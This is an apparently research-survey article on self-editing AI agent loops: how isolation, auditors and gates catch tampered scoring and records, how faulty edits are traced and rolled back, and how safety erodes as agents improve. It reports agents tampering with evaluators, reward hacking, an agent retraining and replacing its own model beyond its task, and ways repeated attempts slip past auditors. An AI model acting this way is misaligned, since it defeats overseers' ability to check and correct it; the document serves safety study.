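Recording is harder because locking a log file isn't enough if the agent's own code controls what gets written to it, as in the marker case. Something outside the agent has to make the record. For tool calls, the environment that runs each command could log it, and the detector could compare that log with the commands reported in the model's output. The agent could still change its own notes, but the official score wouldn't depend on them.

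Edits to how versions run make up 42% of ADAS's findings and 41% of ScientistOne's. Isolation can't prevent most of them, because the loop exists to change how the agent works. Locking the agent's whole procedure would also block every improvement, so somebody has to judge whether a particular change breaks the rules. A time limit or a cap on attempts can be kept outside the agent, but a required checking step inside its workflow often can't.

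The table gives a rough division of the work.

| What the edit changes | What isolation can prevent | What an auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Changes to official scores and reference answers | Whether the agent exploits gaps in a correctly running evaluator |
| Selection | Changes to the gate or the parent rule | Misleading claims in the notes attached to an edit |
| Recording | Changes to logs made outside the agent | Omissions in the agent's own notes and summaries |
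| Running | Changes to external limits and permissions | Skipped steps and altered procedures |
| Passing on | Changes to the official archive | Faulty code or memories that new versions copy |

An auditor is also too unreliable to decide alone. A gate that simply followed Luna's verdicts would reject nearly half of the clean iterations with ten edits each, assuming the error rate on planted edits holds. It would also accept about a quarter of the tampering.

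Repeated attempts make the second problem worse. If a loop proposed a tampered edit four times and Luna judged each version independently, at least one would pass about 69% of the time. This can happen even if the loop has no information about the auditor, because the gate keeps any edit that passes. The agent can adapt less when it learns less about why the auditor rejected an edit, as with the hidden audit in SEAL.

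A cheap auditor is more useful for deciding what to examine next. Luna could screen every iteration, and a stronger model or a person could review the ones it flags. This would reduce false alarms without a full review of every iteration, but it can't recover the cases that Luna misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged iterations would help estimate how many it misses. Isolation also reduces the auditing work, since nobody has to decide whether an edit to the scoring code was innocent if the official score never uses the edited code.

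## Can a bad edit be traced and removed later?

An edit that gets past both the gate and the auditor stays in the harness, and later edits build on it. Some of the suspected tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents persisted this way until the end of the run. Removing such an edit requires a record of where it came from.

Provenance has three uses. A team can use it to explain a score, by finding which edit changed which results, and to help undo a change, by finding what depends on it. It can also prove origin, for instance when a company suspects that a rival's agent descends from its own harness. These uses need different records. A private log of every edit helps with the first two, but it can't show what is inside a rival's agent.

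### One faulty edit and three descendants

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's documents, and a loop has made ten edits to its harness. Edit 3 added a note that the document store writes dates with the month first. The store actually writes the day first, so the agent reads 04/07 as 7 April when it means 4 July. Few of the gate's tasks depended on such dates, so the edit passed. Three later edits built on it:

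- Edit 5 added a function that sorts search results by date, with the month first.
- Edit 8 added a skill for finding the latest version of a contract, which calls that function.
- Edit 9 condensed the agent's notes and repeated the date rule in new words.

Deleting edit 3 removes only the original note. Edit 5 turned the note's rule into code and edit 9 paraphrased it, so the agent still sorts dates wrongly, picks the wrong contract and reads the reworded rule. Searching the harness for the note's wording finds neither the code nor the paraphrase.

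If the loop had recorded which earlier edits each new one used, the record would contain the links 3→5, 3→9 and 5→8. Following them from edit 3 would lead to all three descendants. Edit 8 would be the hardest to find by reading, since it doesn't mention date formats.

| Repair | Faulty content left | Sound work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete edit 3 | Edits 5, 8 and 9 | None |
| Delete edit 3 and its recorded descendants | None, if the record is complete | Useful parts of edits 5, 8 and 9 |
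| Restore the snapshot from before edit 3 | None | Edits 4, 6, 7 and 10, and useful parts of 5, 8 and 9 |
| Restore that snapshot and repeat the later rounds | None, if the loop doesn't make the same mistake again | Depends on what the loop writes the second time |

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) develops the last option for removing an item from a running agent. The method restores the latest checkpoint from before the item entered, then replays the later observations without it and regenerates whatever the agent derived from them. The earlier the fault entered, the more work the loop has to repeat, which here would be seven rounds.

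### Skills that inherit mistakes

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied inherited defects in an agent that writes itself skills. After each round of tasks, a model turns the records of the agent's attempts into new skills. The pool after round $r$ is

$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r), \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}),$$

where $S_r$ is the set of new skills, $\pi$ is the process that writes them and $G$ is the gate. The second expression is the source of the trouble. The process writes new skills with the existing pool in its context, so a mistake in an old skill can shape a new one that never mentions it.

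The researchers ran five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, using the model Hy3 and three attempts per task. The agent passed 46% with three hand-written skills and no loop.

| Round | Skills, no gate | Pass rate, no gate | Skills, with gates | Pass rate, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
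| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

They call the pool size with the highest pass rate, $k^*$, a tipping point beyond which new skills do more harm than good. In this run it was 105. The model doesn't predict that number, because $k^*$ is defined as the pool size at the observed peak.

The researchers then tried to repair the ungated pool from round 5, whose pass rate had fallen 12.3 points from the peak. Removing eight skills identified as harmful sources recovered 1.7 points, and removing their descendants as well recovered 6.7. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving Git conflicts had led to two more, for merging and rebasing. Both remained after the researchers removed the first, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

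Shang and colleagues conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible", but their experiment shows only that selective removal is hard. The agent's weights never changed, so restoring a snapshot of the 105 skills from round 3 would bring back the agent that scored 62%. It would also discard the 74 skills added later.

The measurements are also noisy. The 1.7-point recovery amounts to two or three attempts out of 150, and the difference between two such scores could have a standard error of up to 5.8 points. The 12.3-point fall starts from the best of five rounds, and luck probably raised that round's score. The rise and fall is weak evidence of a tipping point, because five different scores in random order rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time.

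It is also unclear what counts as a descendant. The formal definition includes any skill written while the faulty one was in context. Since the whole pool is in context, that would cover every skill from later rounds, and full cleanup would be nearly the same as restoring a snapshot. The Git example suggests the researchers used a narrower definition in practice.

After an attacker's faulty skill was withdrawn in *EVOMAL* (2026), it kept spreading with one model but not with two others. The outcome depended on whether the agent could still retrieve the copies it had written itself.

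### Checking before storage

The gated runs in the table tested each skill before the agent could use it. A program checked the skill's format, and the agent attempted 14 separate tasks with and without the skill. A model then checked for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions. Finally, the system built the active set one skill at a time, adding a skill only if it raised the whole set's score.

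Leaving out the 14-task comparison lowered the final pass rate by 10 points. Leaving out the joint selection lowered it by 8, the model's review by 4, and the format check by 2. Skills that pass on their own can apparently still conflict with each other, as the reminder rules in HarnessX did.

Most of these scores come from the tasks that supplied the skills. On 25 tasks that neither the loop nor the gates had used, the gated pool raised Hy3 from 32% to 44%, a gain of 12 points (three tasks), compared with 26 points on the original 50 tasks. On 200 short command-line tasks from another benchmark, the supposedly contaminated pool of 179 skills scored 65.5%, higher than the hand-written skills (57.5%) but lower than the gated pool (69.0%).

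Skills are worth checking before they are added, even if bad ones can be removed later. A check happens once, while a bad skill can do harm on every later task and influence every later skill. Cleaning up also requires someone to notice the fault and find the later skills it affected.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding descendants

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows what a complete dependency record would allow. When someone deletes or corrects a stored item, the method takes everything derived from it out of use, then tries to rebuild those items from material that is still valid. A rebuilt item returns only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has also returned.

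Rebuilding costs effort, so the method chooses which items are worth it. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it rebuilds item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ the item's value and $c_i$ its cost. The method maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the net values in the date example are −1 for edit 5, +3 for edit 8 and −1 for edit 9. Edit 5 isn't worth rebuilding alone, but edit 8 needs it, so the best choice is to rebuild both for a total of +2 and leave edit 9 out.

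After a change to their source, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use in six existing memory systems. MemoRepair left none in use, but its design guarantees this when the dependency record is complete, as it was in these experiments. It restored only about 5% to 45% of the affected items it had considered repairable, depending on the benchmark and type of change. Even attempting every possible repair did little better, so withdrawing the items derived from a faulty one can mean losing most of them.

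Complete dependency records are hard to get. *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what a system read only approximates what its output depended on. This problem is extreme in a harness because the model reads the whole system prompt before writing any edit. If everything it read counted as a dependency, almost every edit would be recorded as depending on every earlier one.

Routine maintenance can also destroy the links. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that systems that merge memories into summaries lose the lineage a later deletion would have to follow. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed memory system in which the step that merged similar lessons kept only a fixed list of fields. That step silently dropped the number of experiences supporting each lesson, which a later step needed. The developers added a test that fails if merging changes the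 total count.

### A loop that logs everything

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, Yohei Nakajima's system that makes the log the agent's primary record. The system adds every model call, tool result and rule change as an event to an append-only list. Each event can point to the one that caused it. The system computes the agent's current state from the list and stores model responses so that it can replay a run without calling the model again. It can also start a new branch from any earlier event.

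Nakajima argued that this would make self-modification easy to audit and reverse, but he didn't test it. *Regimes* is his later attempt to run an improvement loop on ActiveGraph. The agent answers questions about long chat histories from the benchmark LongMemEval-S, and the loop works as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** The agent answers 50 questions. The loop uses the benchmark's record of where the evidence lies to sort the failures by cause. For example, the evidence may have been cut off for lack of space, or the agent may have had it and still answered wrongly.
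2. **Choice of repair point.** Each cause has a fixed place for a repair: the scoring of retrieved text, the selection and order of that text, or the prompt for answering. The loop skips causes that none of these could fix.
3. **Patch.** A model writes a small change for that point.
4. **Static checks.** The loop rejects forbidden imports, a wrong function format or more than 2,000 characters of added prompt.
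5. **Sandbox run.** The patch has to run without crashing.
6. **In-sample test.** On the same 50 questions, the targeted kind of failure must become rarer and the overall score must not fall.
7. **Held-out test.** On 100 other questions, the loop compares the agent with and without the patch, leaving earlier patches in place. It keeps the patch if the score doesn't fall.

The last step removes one patch by its identifier, so it is a small working example of rollback. Removal is much easier here than in the date example because the patch is tested before anything else builds on it.

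The table shows the results for five random splits of the benchmark.

| Split | Score before | Score after | Answers fixed / broken | Patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 74% | 82% | 10 / 2 | 1 |
| Seed 11 | 77% | 83% | 8 / 2 | 2 |
| Seed 23 | 71% | 76% | 7 / 2 | 1 |
| Seed 5 | 78% | 88% | 11 / 1 | 4 |
| Seed 101 | 78% | 79% | 7 / 6 | 6 |

These are validation scores, since the gate used the same 100 questions to choose the patches. The splits also share one pool of 500 questions. The gains for seeds 5 and 7 are each statistically significant when tested separately, but only the gain for seed 5 remains significant after correcting for testing five splits. When a smaller model wrote patches for the same agent, the gains were similar on three splits, and the gate accepted no patches on the other two.

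### What the log and the gates each did

The loop wrote 44 patches and kept 14. Static checks rejected one, the in-sample test rejected 27 and the held-out test rejected two. By these counts, the in-sample test made nearly all the rejections, although the paper's abstract credits the held-out test with rejecting many overfit patches.

With seed 101, the last gate was too permissive. Measured one at a time, the five prompt patches changed the score by +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. The last two broke about as many answers as they fixed, but they passed because a patch only had to avoid lowering the score. Nakajima suggests requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when gains level off.

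The log made it possible to examine these decisions afterwards, but it didn't affect them. An ordinary program with the same gates could have made the same decisions, and *Regimes* includes no comparison with one. For instance, one kept patch was an instruction to always use the most recent value when a question concerned updated information. The benchmark gave the updated-information label to a question about how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes. That question required counting, and a correct answer became wrong. Matching individual answers to the text of the patch explains the error, which an average score can't do.

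That explanation depends on what the log contains. Two earlier runs had recorded only average scores on the held-out questions, so replaying them couldn't recover the individual answers. Outsiders can recalculate Nakajima's statistics because he published the results for each question, but they can't replay the runs without the stored model responses, which he didn't publish.

*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) later checked ActiveGraph's claims on 5,540 public logs. At all 317,296 possible branching points, the log was enough to reconstruct the agent's recorded state. But 11% of those points fell between a request to a model and the model's response, so the agent couldn't safely continue from them. Another 38% were safe only if the system reused stored results instead of repeating the calls.

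Restoring an agent to an earlier point in a log also doesn't reverse its external actions. If a faulty edit caused the agent to send an email or make a payment, that action still stands, but the restored version has no record of it.

### Marks in copied harnesses

Proving where a copied harness came from is harder because the copier controls the files and can discard any log. The owner needs a mark that survives inside the copy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, tested whether marks survive when someone runs a leaked harness through a self-editing loop. The loop has no information about the mark, but it may rewrite the file that contains it.

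Existing marks did poorly under GEPA, a published loop that rewrites prompts and code. KGW, a statistical pattern in word choice, survived in none of 12 copies because GEPA rewrote the whole prompt. KGW survived 21 of 24 rounds of HarnessX, which edits piece by piece. AgentMark, which marks an agent's behaviour, survived in 5 of 12 copies. It often failed because GEPA saved its two code files as one that wouldn't load. When the researchers put the code in a single file, AgentMark survived in 9 of 12 copies.

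Li and colleagues then designed their own mark for agents that search for objects in ALFWorld's simulated homes. The harness contains a table of likely places for each object. Some places are almost equally likely, and a secret key determines their order. The agent searches in that order, so the owner can check for the key without seeing the code, by watching at least 40 games. The table also raises the agent's success rate by about 4.6 points, which gives the loop a reason to keep it.

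The researchers detected this mark in 62 of 76 copies whose marked file the loop had rewritten at least once. Survival depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting:

| Loop | Model rewriting the harness | Copies with the mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama 3.3 70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

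gpt-oss-120b damaged the table by copying only a few rows and writing a comment that the rest were unchanged. GEPA then saved this shortened text as the new file. Qwen3.6 sometimes deleted the table, often explaining that it was hard-coded. When the table used numbers instead of place names, a comment explaining the table's source cut the share of rewrites that damaged it from 52.5% to 23.3%.

A detected mark is good evidence of copying, since there was only one false alarm in 1,400 tests of programs that had never carried the mark. But a missing mark proves little, because a copier who knows the method can remove it by shuffling the near-ties, with no measurable loss of performance. Even a copier who doesn't know the method can remove the mark by asking a model for more general code, which destroyed it in 75% to 100% of Qwen3.6's rewrites.

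The same kind of rewrite could also delete a comment naming an edit's source, so a team's record for undoing changes should be stored outside the files that the loop edits. Faults can also survive rewriting. Li and colleagues cite work in which a poisoned component lasted 8 to 21 generations in the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA.

### Accurate records of bad edits

A perfect record of edit 3 would show which model wrote the note, which failure prompted it and which tests it passed, but it would not show that the dates were the wrong way round. Provenance helps a team act on a fault only after a test, a user or an auditor has found it.

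An accurate record can even keep a bad version in use. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check permission before acting. To save time, a loop might edit such a program to store the result of a check and reuse it until the user's access token changes. The edit passes every test at first. Then the service starts letting users delegate permission to each other, and permission can end without the token changing. The edited program keeps acting on permission that no longer exists.

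The researchers followed 48 runs through such changes. In 22 of them, the loop kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old scores, although the archive already held a correct one. GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor in all 22. When the researchers rescored the archives under the new rules and let the search continue, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the updated tests. Three of those programs still acted without permission in separately written tests.

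Finding the fault doesn't remove it if the gate can only reject new edits. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed, a rule that kept the current program left the fault in place every time. Returning to the original program fixed all 14.

The original worked because it rechecked permission on every request, but older versions aren't always safe. Some programs that had passed every earlier test failed after the change, so a version needs to pass the current tests before a team restores it. In another experiment, a rule change made every stored version fail, and the system had to pause the agent until the loop wrote a program that passed.

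## Can an agent improve at its task and become less safe?

An agent can lose safe behaviour even if nobody attacks it, the tests run correctly and the rules around it stay the same. The task score doesn't measure habits such as asking permission before deleting files, so an edit that removes such a habit can still pass the gate.

These losses can add up. A well-trained model might start by refusing 98% of harmful requests, so its refusal rate can fall much further than it can rise. If each accepted edit cuts that rate by 3% of its current value, the agent will refuse only 72% of harmful requests after ten edits, and the task score won't show the drop.

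Refusing can even lower the agent's score, because most benchmarks contain only tasks that the agent should finish. An edit that makes the agent more ready to act is therefore more likely to pass the gate.

### Memories of harmless tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss in agents that change their memory, workflow, tools or model weights. Refusals fell most when agents changed their memory. SE-Agent is a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. The researchers ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of ordinary software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, then gave it requests for malicious code from the benchmark RedCode-Gen.

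Giving the agent its stored strategies, without changing the model's weights, cut its refusal rate on these requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent presumably tried to comply but didn't produce anything the benchmark counted as harmful.

This result comes from one agent with one model, and the comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the fall or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly address both problems in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of harmless web or household tasks and measured attack success on three safety benchmarks. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14.0 percentage points. On BrowserART, which tests browser agents,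 it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are good evidence for the direction of the effect, although every increase was smaller than SE-Agent's.

To test the effect of prompt length, the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of equal length. Attacks on GPT-4o in BrowserART succeeded 51% of the time with memories from ReasoningBank and 38% of the time with the extra instructions. The extra instructions did less harm than the memories in all ten comparisons.

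Zhao and colleagues also read the cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to do a task, and the agent followed the same steps in situations where it should have stopped. For instance, lighting something in a kitchen may be harmless in one task and dangerous in another.

Some of the lost safety had come only from the agent's incompetence. In 18% to 39% of the cases on the household benchmark, depending on the model, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because it couldn't write valid commands. Almost any improvement would have removed that protection, so a safety test should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

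Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This resembles proxy gaming, except that the agent learned the bad proxy during use.

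The researchers then wrote 40 such histories by hand for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one, a user had been shot and the medical agent told them to breathe deeply. None of the seven models responded unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. These figures measure how strongly models follow a misleading history, not how often an agent would build one up by itself.

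### A workflow and a tool that looked harmless

The workflow experiment comes closest to a loop with a gate. Shao and colleagues let AFlow edit a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds and kept the version that scored best on programming problems. The agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Nothing in the final workflow looks dangerous. It generates three answers, then selects or combines them. This last step favoured detailed answers, which ranked working malicious code above a version that only printed what the code would have done. Generating three answers may also have lowered the refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing and the last step always passed over refusals, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. That is close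 to the measured 5.6%, but it can't be the whole explanation, because repeated attempts by one model at a low temperature tend to agree.

To test tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks. The first led the agent to write a tool, and the second was riskier and let the agent reuse it. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and then use it on an archive whose file names point outside the chosen folder. Across 25 such cases and eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This total includes 34.5% in which the tool was faulty and 31.0% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely.

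These rates show the limits of testing a tool when the agent creates it, but they don't measure drift, because the experiment had no comparison with agents that wrote new code each time. In a separate example of these limits, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and the tool would have passed a test on those records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients.

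### Reminders recover part of the loss

Shao and colleagues tried simple instructions as a remedy. They told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and they added to the workflow's last step an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
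| SE-Agent's memory | Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Attack success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Hand-written histories | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The instructions restored about a quarter of the lost refusals in each of the first two systems. In a self-editing loop, they would also be in text that the loop can edit. If they lower the task score, a later edit can delete them and pass the gate.

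Zhao and colleagues tested another remedy by adding memories from 50 harmful tasks. When those memories included refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When they contained only successful harmful actions, attack success kept rising.

### When the loop trains the model

Loops that train a model's weights show the same drift. Shao and colleagues found lower safety scores in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) measured the decline in three small models under two training methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% after 500 training steps.

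Their remedy penalises changes to the internal features they identified as causing refusals, which make up fewer than 2% of a model's features. They report that this preserved safety better than rewarding safe answers did. It wouldn't have helped SE-Agent, because that agent became less safe without any change to its weights.

Training is also harder to undo than a harness edit. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that weight changes "cannot be precisely rolled back". A team can restore an old copy of the model, but it can't easily remove one bad update and keep the later ones. Shao and colleagues tried to repair a self-trained model with extra safety training, which raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%.

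Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tried to correct the drift during training. They added a supervisor, which is a separate language model, to two existing loops, AZR and R-Zero, in which a model invents tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. The supervisor reviews the proposed task, plan, reasoning, output and test result. It describes problems without supplying answers, and a summary of its comments goes into the system prompt for the next step.

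The table gives attack success, where lower is better, and resistance to reward hacking, the share of cases where the model doesn't exploit a shortcut suggested by past feedback.

| Loop and model | Attack success: start | Loop | With ANCHOR | Resistance: start | Loop | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Coder-3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| AZR, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 56.1% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
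| AZR, Coder-7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.2% | 58.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| AZR, Coder-14B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

Compared with the unsupervised loop, ANCHOR lowered attack success for all six models and never reduced resistance. Average coding and mathematics scores stayed within two points of the unsupervised loop's. A fixed safety prompt alone produced about a third of the average improvement on each safety measure, so most of the benefit came from the supervisor's continuing feedback.

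Four of the six supervised models still ended less safe than their starting model on at least one of the two measures. Many of the differences are small. The resistance scores are all multiples of about 2.4 points, which suggests a test of 41 cases. If so, AZR's 14B model improved by only two cases. The published scores average three evaluations, which doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

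Shi and colleagues got most of the benefit by reviewing 30% to 40% of the material, and even full review added at most 16% to the time per training step. Feedback on test results mattered most, since removing it worsened the five main measures by an average of 14.3%. But the supervisor can't reject an update, so a harmful one takes effect even if the supervisor has criticised it.

### An agent that replaced its own model

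In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular published tests in which an agent changed the model without being told to. Teams that edit only a harness may therefore be wrong to assume that the model stays fixed. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, a coding agent running on one of Alibaba's Qwen models was maintaining an application that turned plain-language requests into a fictional query language. The testers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to fix the problem and gave it full command-line access.

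The agent trained the application's model further and deployed the new version instead of repairing the application's code. Because the agent ran on the same model, it had also replaced its own model.

In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors. The testers then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, which then stopped refusing questions about the competitors.

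The second result is less surprising than the first, because the testers had complained about refusals and the agent had no reason to think this refusal was deliberate. TechRadar gives no figure for how often either outcome occurred. Still, one success shows that a list of editable parts doesn't protect the other parts if the agent has permission to change them. A safety result applies only to the harness and model that were tested together, so the gate should record which model it tested and repeat the safety tests if the model changes.

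### Safety tests in the gate

The obvious control is to make safety a condition of acceptance. Let $R$ be the share of harmful test requests that a version refuses. The gate could accept a candidate with a better task score only if

$$R_{\text{candidate}} \ge R_{\text{original}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for noise. Comparing with the original version, rather than with the incumbent as SEAL does, stops small permitted losses from adding up.

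This condition would have caught the largest losses above with few tests. Out of 50 requests from RedCode-Gen, SE-Agent would refuse about 50 before it used its memories and 27 afterwards, while refusals by AFlow's agent would fall from about 18 to 3. The gate would also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because an agent that refuses everything has a perfect $R$.

Rare failures are much harder to catch. If an agent acts unsafely with probability $p$ on each test, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a 3% failure rate therefore has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests. A perfect result on 100 tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, which may be far too high for an agent that can delete files or make payments. Like any validation set, the safety tests also become less reliable if the loop keeps using them to select edits.

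A gate can also test the wrong kind of safety. R-Zero's 8B model would have passed a gate based on attack success, which fell from 19.2% to 12.8%. Over the same training, its resistance to reward hacking fell from 61.0% to 34.1%. Irregular's competitor rule shows a similar problem, because no general benchmark of harmful requests would contain those fictional names. Builders can cover such rules by writing a test for each restriction they add, but those tests won't cover behaviour they took for granted.

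The timing of the test also matters. A gate that checks tools only when they are added would miss the cases in which an agent later used a sound tool unsafely. A gate that checks only edits to the harness would miss the refund lesson, which the agent stored during ordinary work, so new memories would have to go through the gate as well.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that doesn't need a written test for each kind of harm. In one example, an agent has to cross a room without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. After either of two edits, the agent gets across with the same score and number of steps, but after one of them it knocks the sushi aside. A gate that checks only the score and step count will accept both edits or reject both, however strict its threshold is.

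DoppelVet searches for an alternative edit that gives the gate exactly the same evidence as the candidate but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting point and has a language model judge whether the candidate is riskier than the alternative. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever option comes first. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

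Duan and colleagues tested this on small grid-based games and on memories for customer-service agents. They measured how often a judge model gives a randomly chosen harmful edit a higher risk score than a harmless one; guessing would score 0.5. The average across nine judge models rose from 0.762 to 0.940 in the games and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer service. Over ten rounds of self-editing in the games, the share of runs that became less safe at any point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%.

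The games are a favourable setting because their possible programs are few enough to list and a run is easy to repeat exactly. For written memories, a model has to generate the alternatives, and the improvement was smaller. The comparison also shows only which of two edits looks safer, so if both do the same damage, the judge cannot detect it by comparing them.

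## Can a harmful edit be predicted before it is tested?

Most of the controls so far test an edit by running it. A loop could instead try to predict the result from the edit itself. Predictions can catch some edits that break the agent outright, but they are much worse at identifying which tasks the agent will get worse at after a sensible-looking edit.

### Plausible edits and useful ones

A language model that writes an edit is making a kind of prediction, because it proposes a change that looks likely to help. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such edits help. Each editor saw ten failures by an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B and wrote one patch for the agent's harness. The researchers then applied the patch to the benchmark's other tasks. They did this for online shopping, household tasks and database queries, using three different sets of failures.

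| Editor | Patches that could be installed, out of 9 | Change in success on 1,270 other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | −4.3 ± 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | −0.4 ± 3.6 |
| Harness-R1 (9B) | 9 | +8.9 ± 1.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the three sets. Three sets are too few to show that either large model's patches did harm on average, but neither model produced a consistent gain.

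Harness-R1 is a much smaller model that learned from the results of its own patches. During training, it wrote eight patches for each batch of failures. The researchers reran the agent with each patch and used the change in the agent's score as Harness-R1's reward. In one case, the agent bought products before choosing a required colour or size. Harness-R1's patch blocks the purchase until the agent has chosen, and it raised the number of fully successful tasks in a batch of ten from two to five.

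Harness-R1 has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on thousands of tasks from the same three benchmarks. But familiarity with the benchmarks probably doesn't explain its whole lead, because another 9B editor also trained on patches for them and helped the agent less. That editor learned only by imitating GPT-5.5's patches, after the researchers had removed those that lowered the agent's score. In the main test, the agent succeeded on 44.3% of tasks without a patch, 46.4% with the imitating editor and 53.6% with Harness-R1. With patches from six large models that had no special training, it succeeded on between 44.3% and 48.8%.

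### Do stronger models write better edits?

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had seven models take turns editing the harnesses of the same three agents. Their loop applied every edit without a gate. On each of three benchmarks, the best editor's average gain exceeded the worst editor's by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3-235B was the best editor on SWE-bench Verified and the worst on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the best on SkillsBench, with a gain of 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

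The rankings change so much between benchmarks that many of these differences may be noise, which could hide a small advantage for stronger models. The editors also changed only skills, prompts and memories, and control code may be harder to edit well.

The effect of an edit depended more on the agent that used it. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain from any of three editors was 2.6 points for Opus 4.6, 19.3 for Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B. Opus had little room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room, but it loaded the skills only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for the strong models. A forecast based only on an edit's text would not account for these differences between agents.

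### Does a failure lead to the right edit?

Self-editing loops show the editor a failed task on the assumption that the failure reveals what to change. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this assumption using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system usually picks the task at random from the parent agent's failures. If the failure guides the edit, the new version should therefore solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

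Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points for the prompting task. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. In simulations where edits had an average effect of zero, selection alone produced a median best score of 51%, close to the 50% that the real system reached. Selection alone could therefore have produced the real gains, though the simulations don't prove that it did.

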